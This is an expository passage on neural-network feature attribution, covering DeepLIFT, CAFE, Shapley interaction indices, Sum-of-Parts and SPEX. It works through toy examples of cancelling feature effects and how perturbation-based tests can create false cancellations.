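*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which uses differences from a baseline instead of gradients. DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input, and records how much each unit changes. It then divides the change in the output among the units of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input features, whose scores add up to the total change in the output.

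Suppose the sum entering an activation function changes by Δz from the baseline to the input, and the function's output changes by Δy. DeepLIFT's simpler Rescale rule multiplies every contribution to Δz by the same ratio, Δy/Δz. If the contributions cancel so that Δy is 0 while Δz is not, the ratio is 0, so the rule reduces every contribution to 0. The Rescale rule therefore also gives two zeros on the chest-pain unit.

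The RevealCancel rule works as follows:

1. Add up the contributions that raise the sum, giving Δz⁺, and those that lower it, giving Δz⁻.
2. Calculate the effect of each total on the output, once without the other total and once with it, and average the two results:

   Δy⁺ = ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁺) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z₀ + Δz⁻)]

   Δy⁻ = ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁻) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z₀ + Δz⁺)]

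3. Multiply the positive contributions by Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and the negative ones by Δy⁻/Δz⁻.

The second step computes Shapley values for a game with only two players, the positive total and the negative total. For the chest-pain unit, Δz⁺ is 0.9 and Δz⁻ is −1. The first formula gives ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0 = 0.45 and the second gives −0.45, so both features now have nonzero scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues motivate the rule with a network that returns the smaller of two positive numbers, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), with a baseline of 0 for both. Suppose first that a is larger. The sum entering the ReLU has a positive part a and a negative part −b, so

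Δy⁺ = ½a + ½(a − b) = a − b/2

Δy⁻ = ½ × 0 + ½[(a − b) − a] = −b/2

The output equals a minus the ReLU's value, so when a is larger, a gets a − (a − b/2) = b/2 and b gets b/2. When b is larger, the ReLU returns 0, its two parts are a/2 and −a/2, and each input gets a/2. In both cases, each input gets half of min(a, b).

The Rescale rule credits only the smaller number. With a = 3 and b = 1, the ratio at the ReLU is 2/2 = 1, so a gets 3 − 3 = 0 and b gets 1. Integrated gradients also credits only b, because a stays larger than b along the whole path from the baseline, so small changes in a never affect the minimum.

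The paper's experiments are small by today's standards. In one, Shrikumar and colleagues used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase from a handwritten digit to turn it into another digit. Over 1,000 images, RevealCancel did this better than the other backward methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that flat regions of the network caused few problems on these images.

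The other experiment used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained binding patterns for both the GATA1 and TAL1 proteins. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, even when both patterns were present. RevealCancel never did, but it picked up noise. Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using the Rescale rule in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the layer after them.

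### A small network for XNOR

RevealCancel keeps the two signs apart inside a unit, but it adds up each feature's contributions in the end. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, show the consequence with a network that computes XNOR from two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)  output = 1 − h₁ − h₂

At (1, 1), both hidden units receive 1 − 1 = 0 and return 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. The gradient is undefined at this input, and software normally sets a ReLU's gradient to 0 there. Gradient × input therefore gives 0 to both features. Integrated gradients does too, because the gradient is undefined along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and is set to 0 in the same way.

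RevealCancel assigns nonzero contributions at the hidden units, but they cancel at the output. At h₁, the positive part is 1 and the negative part is −1, so the formulas give +½ to x₁ and −½ to x₂. At h₂ the signs are reversed. The output subtracts both units, so x₁ gets −½ through h₁ and +½ through h₂, for a total of 0, and x₂ also gets 0. The Shapley values of XNOR are also zero with this baseline, so RevealCancel matches them here and still misses the dependence.

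### How CAFE works

CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) gives every feature two scores, one for its positive effects and one for its negative effects, and keeps the two separate throughout the network. It also gives the biases two scores. *Hidden Conflicts* (2025) is a rewritten version of the *CAFE* paper that adds a formal theory and more experiments.

The method has a rule for each kind of layer. In the input layer, a feature's difference from its baseline becomes its positive score if the feature is above the baseline and its negative score if it is below. In a linear layer, the method multiplies each score by the corresponding weight, so a negative weight turns positive scores into negative ones and vice versa. It then adds up the positive scores and the negative scores separately.

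The activation rule is harder, because the effect of one input depends on the others. CAFE computes two quantities for each sign. The linear flow is based on the change that actually occurred in the unit's output, and the peak flow adds the changes that would have occurred without the opposing inputs. A setting c between 0 and 1, the conflict sensitivity, determines the mix:

passed on = (1 − c) × linear flow + c × peak flow

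For ReLU units with a baseline of zero, the rule reduces to two cases. Let P be the sum of the positive scores entering the unit and M the sum of the negative ones.

- If P is greater than M, the unit is active and passes on all of P and all of M, whatever the value of c.
- Otherwise, the unit returns 0 and passes on cP as a positive total and cP as a negative total. The negative total cannot exceed this amount, because the negative inputs had only P to cancel.

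In the XNOR network with c = 1, h₁ passes on +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and h₂ does the opposite. The output's negative weights reverse all four signs, so each feature ends up with +1 and −1, and the bias with +1. With c = 0, both features would get zeros, as under the older methods.

The table compares the methods on the four examples. The CAFE entries use c = 1, and the four-word network is the one described above.

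| Method | Chest pain; worse with breathing | min(3, 1) | XNOR at (1, 1) | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0; 0 | 0; 1 | 0; 0 | 0 for each |
| Integrated gradients | 0; 0 | 0; 1 | 0; 0 | +½ for praise, −½ for complaint |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0; 0 | 0; 1 | 0; 0 | +½ for praise, −½ for complaint |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.45; −0.45 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0; 0 | +½ for praise, −½ for complaint |
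| CAFE | +0.9; −0.9 | +3 and −3; +1 | +1 and −1 for each | +1 and −1 for each |

The last column shows that CAFE gives praise and complaints identical scores, so a reader can tell that effects cancel but not which words raise the output and which lower it. This happens because the network computes OR with one unit that adds to the output and another that subtracts from it. If the network used 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) instead, CAFE would give +½ to each word of praise and −½ to each complaint. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both versions because it depends only on the network's function, while CAFE's scores also depend on how the network computes that function.

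Dejl and colleagues call two sets of features conflicting if removing one changes the output and then removing the other moves it at least part of the way back. They prove that with c = 1 and a zero baseline, CAFE fully reports any conflict within a single unit of a standard ReLU network. The guarantee does not cover conflicts that involve several units, such as the one between the praise and the complaint in the four-word text.

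### Tests of CAFE

The first version of the paper tests CAFE on artificial data with a known structure. Each numerical feature is paired with a yes-or-no feature that cancels its effect when switched on. Dejl and colleagues trained networks on these data and measured how far each method's scores were from the expected scores. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for three of the eight set-ups. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

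| Method | 2 numerical features, ReLU | 5 numerical features, ReLU | 5 numerical features, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.18 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| LIME | 1.69 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | 3.27 | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The size of CAFE's lead probably depends on how the researchers defined the correct scores. If one feature contributes 4 and another cancels it, Shapley values give them +2 and −2, a gradient method gives both zero, and CAFE with c = 1 gives them +4 and −4. If the expected scores are +4 and −4, Shapley values should have about half the error of gradient methods, as they do in the experiment. The experiment shows that CAFE recovers cancelled effects at full size, but not that full size is a better answer than half.

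Real data have no known right answer, so the researchers used a measure called infidelity. They altered the inputs at random, used the scores to predict the change in output, and compared the prediction with the actual change. Lower values are better. These are the results for the smaller of two levels of alteration, on four networks from the OpenXAI benchmark and on networks that predict deaths from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database:

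| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 10.84 | 10.75 | 11.74 | 10.73 | 10.88 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 13.60 | 12.23 | 14.34 | 11.64 | 11.90 |
| Adult (income) | 27.51 | 27.49 | 27.48 | 27.47 | 27.48 |
| German (credit) | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| MIMIC-IV (deaths) | 2.21 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 2.48 |

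Only the gain on HELOC is large. On Adult, Gradient SHAP, which is not in the table, did slightly better than CAFE, scoring 27.27. The middle setting of c beat c = 1 on four of the five datasets and tied on the fifth. Dejl and colleagues suggest that conflicts in real data are more complex, so scores that fully capture them are noisier.

The 2025 version repeats the comparison on seven datasets and adds FT-Transformers, which apply the transformer architecture of language models to tables of data. With c = 0.5, CAFE had lower infidelity than the similarly fast methods on five of the seven datasets. Its handling of conflicts does not seem to be the main reason. For the smaller alterations, raising c from 0 to 0.5 improved the result on two datasets, left it unchanged on one and made it slightly worse on four. On the older kind of network, the same change helped on six datasets and made no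 difference on the seventh.

All these comparisons use a combined score, the positive score minus the negative, because the other methods give only one score. They therefore don't test the separate scores that distinguish CAFE. On XNOR, CAFE's combined score is 0 for both features, so by this measure it would do no better than the other methods.

In further experiments, Dejl and colleagues use the separate scores to calculate a conflict score for each prediction, defined as the smaller of the features' total positive score and total negative score. They trained a network on data in which two features normally agreed. Conflict scores rose on test data in which the features no longer agreed, and fell when one feature was missing. In a similar test with pairs of handwritten digits, conflicts increased when the two digits stopped matching. The researchers describe this work as exploratory, but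 the score could warn, with little computation, that a prediction may depend on features that cancel.

They also estimate that 49% of units in the standard networks and 30% in the FT-Transformers are in conflict. They counted inactive units with non-zero inputs, so the figures measure how often gradient methods might lose information at a unit, but many of these units may have little influence on the prediction.

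### Whether a cancelled effect should count

The +0.9 for chest pain never reached the output. It describes what the unit would have done for a patient whose pain did not get worse with breathing. In Camburu's terms, this is information about the neighbourhood of the input. A doctor may well want it, since with two zeros, the model would seem to have ignored both symptoms. But it may mislead someone who wants to know only what raised or lowered this patient's score.

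Hypothetical effects can also be far larger than the effects that occurred. The *CAFE* paper includes a small GELU network whose output changes by 0.11 between the baseline and the input. With c = 1, the first feature gets scores of +49.16 and −0.05, and the second gets +0.16 and −49.16. With c = 0, the two large scores disappear and the small ones remain. Integrated gradients is not a safe alternative here, because it gives the first feature −5.66 and the second +5.77, although the second could have raised the output by at most 0.16.

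Some effects CAFE reports are impossible. The function ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) is always 0, but at x = 1 CAFE gives +1 to x and −1 to the bias. It treats each unit separately, so it cannot account for the outer ReLU never receiving a positive number. CAFE can also miss a real effect. If a GELU unit receives −2 and −5, the output is almost exactly 0 and both inputs score 0, although −2 alone would lower the output to −0.05.

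RevealCancel involves a similar choice. If a unit responds only above a threshold, sums below that threshold may be pure noise, so Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule, which ignores them. For CAFE, Dejl and colleagues recommend c = 0.5 to users with no particular preference, but the scores are then hard to interpret because a score of 0.45 may be a real effect of that size or half of a cancelled effect of 0.9. Running the method at both c = 0 and c = 1 is more informative. In a ReLU network, inactive units pass on nothing at c = 0, so effects that appear only at c = 1 are hypothetical.

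### Language models

CAFE's published tests on transformers use tabular data. Recent backward methods for language models generally keep a single signed number, though some delay the point at which opposite numbers are added together. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses RelP, which multiplies the score at each activation function f by f(z)/z, where z is the sum entering it. If the inputs cancel exactly under ReLU or GELU, this multiplier is 0 and no score passes further back. If they cancel only approximately under GELU, the multiplier is about ½. Opposite scores then continue towards the input, where they can still cancel, as they do under RevealCancel in the XNOR network. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to score a network's internal parts, has the same problem.

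*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) keeps the paths separate for longer. Its algorithm works back from the model's output through each attention head and neuron separately, giving each a signed credit. It drops a path only if the absolute size of its credit falls below a threshold, so it keeps strong negative paths as well as strong positive ones. It combines positive and negative credits only at the end, when it adds up all the credits that reach the same word. Keeping separate positive and negative totals for each word at that step would be a small change and would give two-sided scores. However, a neuron whose inputs have cancelled to zero would probably still have no credit to pass on.

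Another option is to trace effects back to the network's components rather than all the way to the input. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures how much each layer raises or lowers a word's score when a language model is told not to use that word. In the last three layers, the attention components push the score down, while the feed-forward components push it up, most strongly in the final layer. The contributions add up to the word's final score, so one total per layer would have hidden much of this opposition.

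## Scoring groups and searching for them

Scores for single features do not show how features affect each other. Even CAFE's two-sided scores for the four-word text do not show that "awesome" backs up "amazing" while "horrible" offsets it. Scores for groups of features can show this, but n features form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so an explainer has to limit the size of the groups or have a way to choose which ones to score.

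### Interaction terms

The interaction term of a group is the part of the output that appears only when the whole group is present. For a single feature, it is the change from adding that feature to the empty input. For a pair, it is what remains after subtracting the two single effects:

I({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The general formula adds and subtracts the values of all subsets L of the group T:

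I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) v(L)

Economists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who used it in the 1950s to study bargaining. The dividends of all subsets of S, including the empty one, add up to v(S).

In the four-word rule, "amazing" and "awesome" each raise the output from 0 to 1 on their own, so each has a term of +1. The two together also give an output of 1, so the pair's term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Likewise, "horrible" and "awful" get −1 each and their pair gets +1. The other nine groups get 0. For example, the term for "amazing" and "horrible" as a pair is 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 0.

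These terms distinguish features that back each other up from features that offset each other. The two words of praise each have a positive term and their pair has a negative one, so the second word duplicates the effect of the first. "Amazing" and "horrible" have terms of opposite sign and no pair term, so each keeps its full effect when the other is present, and the two effects add up to zero.

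Single scores cannot show this difference. A model that adds ½ for each word of praise and subtracts ½ for each complaint has the same Shapley values as the four-word rule, +½ and −½. Yet deleting "amazing" from the full text lowers this additive model's output to −½ but leaves the four-word rule's output at 0. The interaction terms distinguish the two models, because every pair in the additive model has a term of 0.

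The terms also explain why removal misses the words. Removing a group G takes away the term of every group that shares a feature with G:

v(N) − v(N∖G) = sum of I(T) over all groups T that overlap G

For "amazing", the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. For both words of praise, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For all four words, the +1 from the praise and the −1 from the complaints add up to 0.

A Shapley value divides each term equally among the group's members, so "amazing" gets 1 − ½ = ½. XNOR's Shapley values come out as zero in the same way, but its interaction terms are still −1, −1 and +2. Single removal, Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets all miss the model that compares OR(a, b) with OR(c, d), but interaction terms detect it because all fifteen of its groups have non-zero terms.

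### Interaction indices and joint Shapley values

An interaction term measures a group's effect when all other features are absent. Several indices also include its effect when other features are present, and most let the user set a maximum group size k.

- The Shapley interaction index repeats the calculation with different sets of other features present and averages the results.
- *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps the plain interaction terms for groups smaller than k. It divides the terms of larger groups among the groups of size k, so that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
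- *Faith-Shap* (2022) looks for the scores that best reproduce v(S) over all subsets, with an exact match for the empty and the full input. With k = 1, this gives the ordinary Shapley values.
- Joint Shapley values, which Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) introduced in *Joint Shapley values*, measure the average effect of adding a whole group at once.

The table applies each formula to the four-word text with k = 2.

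| Group | Interaction term | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | Joint Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word of praise | +1 | +½ | +1 | +1 | +0.18 |
| One word of complaint | −1 | −½ | −1 | −1 | −0.18 |
| Both words of praise | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +0.18 |
| Both words of complaint | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.18 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap match the interaction terms because the rule has no terms for groups of three or more. The Shapley interaction index gives the same pair scores, but its scores do not sum to the output. On the praise side, they add up to ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, although praise raises the output by 1.

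The three-word model from the first section, which returns −1 for "horrible" without praise, shows how the indices differ. Its group of three has a term of −1, which an index with k = 2 must distribute among smaller groups. Shapley–Taylor divides it equally among the three pairs, so "horrible" scores ⅔ with each word of praise, and the two words of praise score −⅓ together. Faith-Shap also adjusts the single words and gives the same pairs ½, ½ and −½. Its scores reproduce every subset's value to within 1/6, compared with ⅓ for Shapley–Taylor. Both indices give the two words of praise a negative score, so both detect that these words back each other up.

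Joint Shapley values measure a group's importance as a whole, whereas interaction indices measure how its members interact. The pair "amazing" and "awesome" scores the same as either word alone, because adding both does no more than adding one. Harris and colleagues point out that if a group's members help separately but the group adds nothing as a whole, interaction indices give the group a negative score. They argue that a measure of the group's importance should give it 0. This helps with cancelling groups, because a score of 0 for the group alongside non-zero scores for its members is a warning sign. In one of their simulations, the model adds two features that always sum to 1. Each feature scores 0.122 and the pair scores 0, which they call a cancellation effect. When the two features vary independently, the pair scores 0.061.

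But joint Shapley values are still averages. Adding "amazing" and "horrible" to a text that contains "awesome" lowers the output by 1, and adding them to a text that contains "awful" raises it by 1. The zero in the last row of the table is the average of these two effects. For XNOR with the baseline (0, 0), each feature and the pair all score 0, so joint Shapley values do not reflect the dependence that the interaction terms show.

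All these scores are symmetric, so a pair has the same score whichever feature comes first. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, instead compute each feature's Shapley-style influence using only subsets that contain a particular other feature. In the four-word text, "amazing" has no influence when "awesome" is present but keeps some when "horrible" is present, so this method also distinguishes features that back each other up from features that offset each other. They tested it on a network that classifies film reviews, with the text "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". "Worst" and "awful" each lost their influence when the other was present. "Surprisingly" lost its influence when "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present, a difference that a symmetric score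 cannot express.

### Sum-of-Parts

How much does an explanation lose by scoring only single features? You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the loss with two kinds of error. Let αᵢ be the score of feature i. The deletion error for a set S compares the actual effect of removing S with the sum of its scores:

| v(N) − v(N∖S) − Σ αᵢ |

The insertion error does the same for adding S to the empty input. The total error is the sum over all subsets S.

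A product of two features already defeats single scores. Take x₁x₂ with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing the first feature, the second or both lowers the output by 1, so the three deletion errors are |1 − α₁|, |1 − α₂| and |1 − α₁ − α₂|. Now

(1 − α₁) + (1 − α₂) − (1 − α₁ − α₂) = 1

whatever the scores are. Three numbers that combine to 1 in this way must have absolute values that add up to at least 1, so the total deletion error is at least 1. Scores of ½ and ½ reach this minimum, and so do 1 and 0. A single score of 1 for the pair, which counts as soon as either feature is removed, has no error at all.

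For larger functions, You and colleagues express the smallest possible total error as a linear program, a type of optimization problem, and prove lower bounds from it. They solved it for d features, with d from 2 to 20. For a product of all the features, the total deletion error grew roughly as e^(0.665d). For a sum of two products that share some features, the total insertion error grew roughly as e^(0.198d). They call exponential growth a conjecture in the paper because it rests on fitted curves, although an earlier summary on the team's blog, DebugML, presents it as a theorem for the sum of two products.

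For the single product, a short calculation shows that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features, d. The features are interchangeable, so giving them all the same score is at least as good as any other choice. When d is even, a score of 2/d each is optimal, and the total error is the number of ways to choose half of the features, minus 1. The error is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty.

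These totals exaggerate the problem, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. Averaged over all subsets, the error for the product is about 0.25 per deletion with two features and 0.18 with twenty. For the sum of two products, the fitted curve gives a total error of about 200 for twenty features, over about a million subsets. The result shows that single scores cannot be exact and that their errors add up to a large total, but it does not show that a typical deletion has a large error.

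You et al. also prove that group scores can bring both errors to zero for any polynomial, with at most one group per term. Interaction terms are group scores, and six of them reproduce the four-word rule exactly, whereas the Shapley values are wrong by ½ for eight of the sixteen subsets.

The Sum-of-Parts method builds groups into the model instead of explaining an existing prediction. One trained component proposes up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the input's features. The original network, unchanged, predicts from each group alone. A second trained component assigns each group a weight, and the final output is the weighted sum of these predictions. The table compares the method's errors with those of the original network and of the best other method that predicts from selected features.

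| Task | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S (image classification), error rate | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.306 |
| CosmoGrid (cosmology), mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension), error rate | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

The groups also matched the labelled objects in ImageNet-S better than those of any other method tested. In the cosmology task, the researchers used the groups to compare how strongly the network relies on empty regions and on dense clusters when it estimates two properties of the universe. But the method's explanations describe the new, less accurate model, and they don't show how the features within a group contribute to its prediction. If a group contained all four words of the four-word rule, its prediction would be 0, and the explanation would not reveal the cancellation.

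### How many model runs it takes to rule out a cancelling group

As mentioned in the first section, Camburu leaves open whether unselected cancelling groups can be ruled out without an exponential number of runs. She asks the same about checking that the selected words form a minimal sufficient subset. If we know nothing about the model except its outputs, both checks require an exponential number of runs.

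Suppose someone has tested a model on the full input, the empty input and every other subset of the features except one, S*, and the output has always been the same. The model could still return a different output for S*. In that case, removing the features outside S* would change the output but removing all the features would not, so the features would form a cancelling group. A procedure must therefore try every subset to guarantee that there are no cancelling groups. Choosing subsets at random does not help much. With 100 features, a million random runs would include S* with a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁴.

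The same argument applies to sufficiency, because any untested subset of the selected words might also give the original prediction. The number of runs needed is very different, though. In Camburu's experiment, the network for appearance left an average of 121 words unselected, far too many to try every subset. The network for palate selected nine words on average, so checking all the subsets of a typical selection takes 512 runs.

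The argument about runs does not apply to a method that can read the network's weights, but the problem is still hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that deciding whether a neural network has a sufficient subset of at most a given size is NP-complete, even with a fixed baseline.

Both results concern the worst case, and real models are probably more regular. In a monotone model, as the first section showed, removing the whole group once is enough. A weaker assumption is that the model has no interaction terms for groups of more than two features. The outputs for the full input, for each single removal and for each removal of a pair then determine all the other subset values. For 100 features, that takes

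1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 runs

If all these outputs are equal, removing any number of features leaves the prediction unchanged. The four-word rule meets the assumption, and removing both words of praise reveals the dependence.

The number of runs rises steeply with group size, from 166,751 for groups of up to three features to about 79 million for groups of up to five. Thresholds also weaken the guarantee. If a change counts only above 0.1, thousands of pairs could each contribute 0.05 undetected, and these contributions would add up when many features are removed together.

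### Sparse search

A model may allow large interactions but have only a few that matter. *SPEX* (Spectral Explainer; Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds those few without testing every group. It borrows a technique for decoding messages sent over noisy lines.

SPEX describes the output with parity functions instead of interaction terms. The parity function of a group is +1 if an even number of its features are present and −1 if an odd number are. Any v(S) is a weighted sum of parity functions, with weights called Fourier coefficients. In the four-word rule, six of the sixteen coefficients are non-zero, each equal to +¼ or −¼. Simple formulas turn the coefficients into interaction terms, Shapley values or any of the indices above. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because they are less sensitive to noise. The interaction term of a group of five adds and subtracts 32 outputs,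 so small errors in those outputs can build up.

The search has three steps:

1. SPEX runs the model on a planned set of masked inputs. The plan sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal only the sum in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most of the large ones end up in a bin without another large one.
2. It repeats the runs with certain features switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. An error-correcting code repairs signs that noise has made unclear.
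3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave others alone in their bins, and repeats the decoding.

The number of runs is roughly C × 2ᵇ × t × log n. In the experiments, C = 3 is the number of ways of sorting the coefficients into bins, 2ᵇ = 256 is the number of bins, and t = 5 is approximately the largest group size the code can identify. With n = 100 features, the total is about 20,000 runs. Because the total grows with the logarithm of n, 1,000 features would take only about 50% more runs.

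Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each input. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single features. For one question about a 128-sentence text, the three sentences in SPEX's strongest group of three were exactly those that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

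One example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies an interaction between them. Masking "never" alone changes the model's rating from positive to negative. If masking both words left the rating unchanged, "never" and "fails" would be a cancelling pair.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by assuming that when a large group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. In two tasks, if a group was among the strongest, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one of its features were too. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, learn such nested patterns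 well. ProxySPEX then computes Fourier coefficients from the trees, and about 200 of them are enough to preserve accuracy.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX on sentiment classification and image captioning with about a tenth of the runs. Across four datasets, it reproduced the models' outputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that scores single features. In their main comparison, Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features.

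They also found that the trees do worse when interactions are not nested. XNOR is an extreme case because the pair has a large Fourier coefficient and the single features have none, so a tree that chooses one feature at a time gains nothing by splitting on either one first. SPEX does not need the coefficients of smaller groups, but both methods can fail if the model has many interactions of similar strength.

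Later work supports the assumption that strong interactions are few. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which few interactions are strong, including a limit on group size. Its experiments used 20 prompts for each pair of model and dataset, with models from BERT-large to Qwen2.5-14B. It uses both AND terms, which need the whole group, and OR terms, which need only one member. With OR terms, the four-word rule takes two terms instead of six: +1 for the praise and −1 for the complaints.

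None of this rules out a cancelling group in a particular prediction. If a model behaved unusually on only one subset of features, every test of average accuracy would miss it. Random masks also remove about half of the features, so with 100 features they almost never produce a nearly complete input. SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore have to infer how the model behaves on nearly complete inputs from heavily masked ones.

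### An order of work

For most predictions, it makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest runs and continue only if the results leave doubt. The table gives the number of runs for 100 features, not counting the run on the full input.

| Step | Model runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each feature | 100 | Features that matter alone, including cancelling pairs |
| Remove each pair | 4,950 | A feature that one other feature backs up |
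| Remove a suspected group, then each side of it | 3 per group | Larger groups that the user can guess |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | Unsuspected groups with nested interactions |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Unsuspected groups, nested or not, if strong interactions are few |

Removing pairs is enough for the four-word rule, but it would miss a version of the rule with three words of praise and three of complaint. For a long text, the user can save runs by testing only pairs of words with similar meanings. The user can also identify suspected groups by comparing Shapley values with a minimal sufficient subset, as in the second section.

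A change after removing a pair of features does not by itself show that they cancel. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that uses five features to choose the best of several answers a language model gave to the same question. One feature compares how often an answer occurs with how often the most common answer does, and another counts the reasoning steps shared by the attempts that reached the answer. On the MATH500 set of mathematics problems, leaving out either of these two features alone made almost no difference, but leaving out both lowered the average accuracy by 5.7% of its original value.

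The two features are therefore jointly relevant, which a test of single features would have missed. They are not a cancelling group, because removing a cancelling group leaves the output unchanged. Marina and colleagues conclude that the ranking model relies on the combination of the two features. The figures fit better with the two features backing each other up, because if the model needed both, losing either one should have lowered accuracy. The experiment measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it does not show how the features affected any single choice.

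If the tests that take less compute find nothing and the prediction matters enough, a sparse search can find candidate groups that nobody suspected. These candidates come from a reconstruction of the model, so the user still needs to test each one on the model itself.

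## Telling a genuine cancellation from one made by the perturbation

Testing whether a group of features cancel each other out means removing features and running the model again, and the removal can itself create the cancellation that the test finds. Removing a word may change what the remaining words refer to, or give the model a kind of input on which it behaves erratically. In either case, removing one word can change the output and removing a second can undo that change, even if the words' effects did not cancel in the original text.

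### A cancelling pair that the model does not use

Camburu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of their beer model that returns only the score for smell. The other rules are unchanged, so "horrible" is still worth −1 and "peculiar" −0.3. For the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the model returns −0.3 because "horrible" attaches to "Tastes" and "peculiar" to "smell".

Here, removing a word means masking it with a neutral token, so the distances between the other words stay the same. Masking "Tastes" leaves "smell" as the only aspect word, so the model attaches "horrible" to "smell". There it overrides the weaker "peculiar", and the score falls to −1. Masking "horrible" as well brings the score back to −0.3. The two words therefore meet both conditions for a cancelling group, even though the model never counted "horrible" against the smell in the original review and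 so had nothing to offset.

Any text without "smell" scores 0. The other eight subsets score as follows:

| Words left besides "smell" | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| Tastes | 0 |
| horrible | −1 |
| peculiar | −0.3 |
| Tastes, horrible | 0 |
| Tastes, peculiar | −0.3 |
| horrible, peculiar | −1 |
| Tastes, horrible, peculiar | −0.3 |

The Shapley values follow from this table. With four features, adding a word has a weight of 1/4 if none or all of the other three are already present, and 1/12 if one or two are. "Tastes" changes the score only if "horrible" and "smell" are both present. It then raises the score by 1 without "peculiar" and by 0.7 with it.

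φ(Tastes) = 1/12 × 1 + ¼ × 0.7 = 0.26

φ(horrible) = 1/12 × (−1) + 1/12 × (−0.7) = −0.14

φ(peculiar) = 2/12 × (−0.3) + ¼ × (−0.3) = −0.13

φ(smell) = 2/12 × (−1.3) + ¼ × (−0.3) = −0.29

In the paper's values, "peculiar", the only opinion about the smell, gets half as much weight as "tastes" and slightly less than "horrible". The minimal sufficient subset, {peculiar, smell}, is a better guide to what the model did.

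For other sentences, minimal sufficient subsets give the misleading result. In one example, the version of the model that scores only taste is given the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." If the first "amazing" and "smell" are both missing, the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes" and the model gives the full score. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore form a minimal sufficient subset, although that "amazing" describes the smell. The Shapley values are more sensible here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

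Camburu concludes in the thesis that neither kind of explainer can separate genuine cancellations from those caused by artefacts. Reading their explanations together, as recommended in the second section for the beer review, doesn't separate them either. In the smell example, "Tastes" and "horrible" have Shapley values of opposite sign and are missing from the minimal sufficient subset, just like "good" and "bad" in the beer review, where the cancellation was genuine.

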